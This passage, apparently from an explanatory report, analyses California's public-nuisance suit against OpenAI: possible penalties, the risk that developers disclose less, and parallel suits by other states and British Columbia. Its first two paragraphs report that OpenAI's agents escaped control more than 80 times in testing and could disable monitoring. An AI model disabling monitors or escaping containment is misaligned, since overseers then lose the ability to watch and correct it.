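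The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. Counting 80 violations by each of the two named companies would bring the total to only $400,000, but it could reach $5 billion if the court held both companies liable for a separate violation for each of a million customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models.

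Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, including its discovery that agents could disable monitoring. Other developers may therefore decide to record and publish less. The court could limit this effect by reducing the penalty if a developer discloses promptly and completely, and increasing it if the developer conceals information. The dispute over whether OpenAI withheld information from investigators would then affect the penalty as well as the verdict.

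OpenAI also has to answer to other forums. Eight other state attorneys general sued it in October over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a school shooting. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which several forums demand different information and judge by different standards. A company may respond by giving them all cautious legal answers, which would leave each forum less well informed.

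By late November, no court had ruled on either of California's claims. Even a complete victory for the state would bind only the defendants, so a court order against OpenAI would not by itself change how Irregular or the UK AI Security Institute contains a model. However, the complaint leaves room for up to 100 further, as yet unnamed, defendants.
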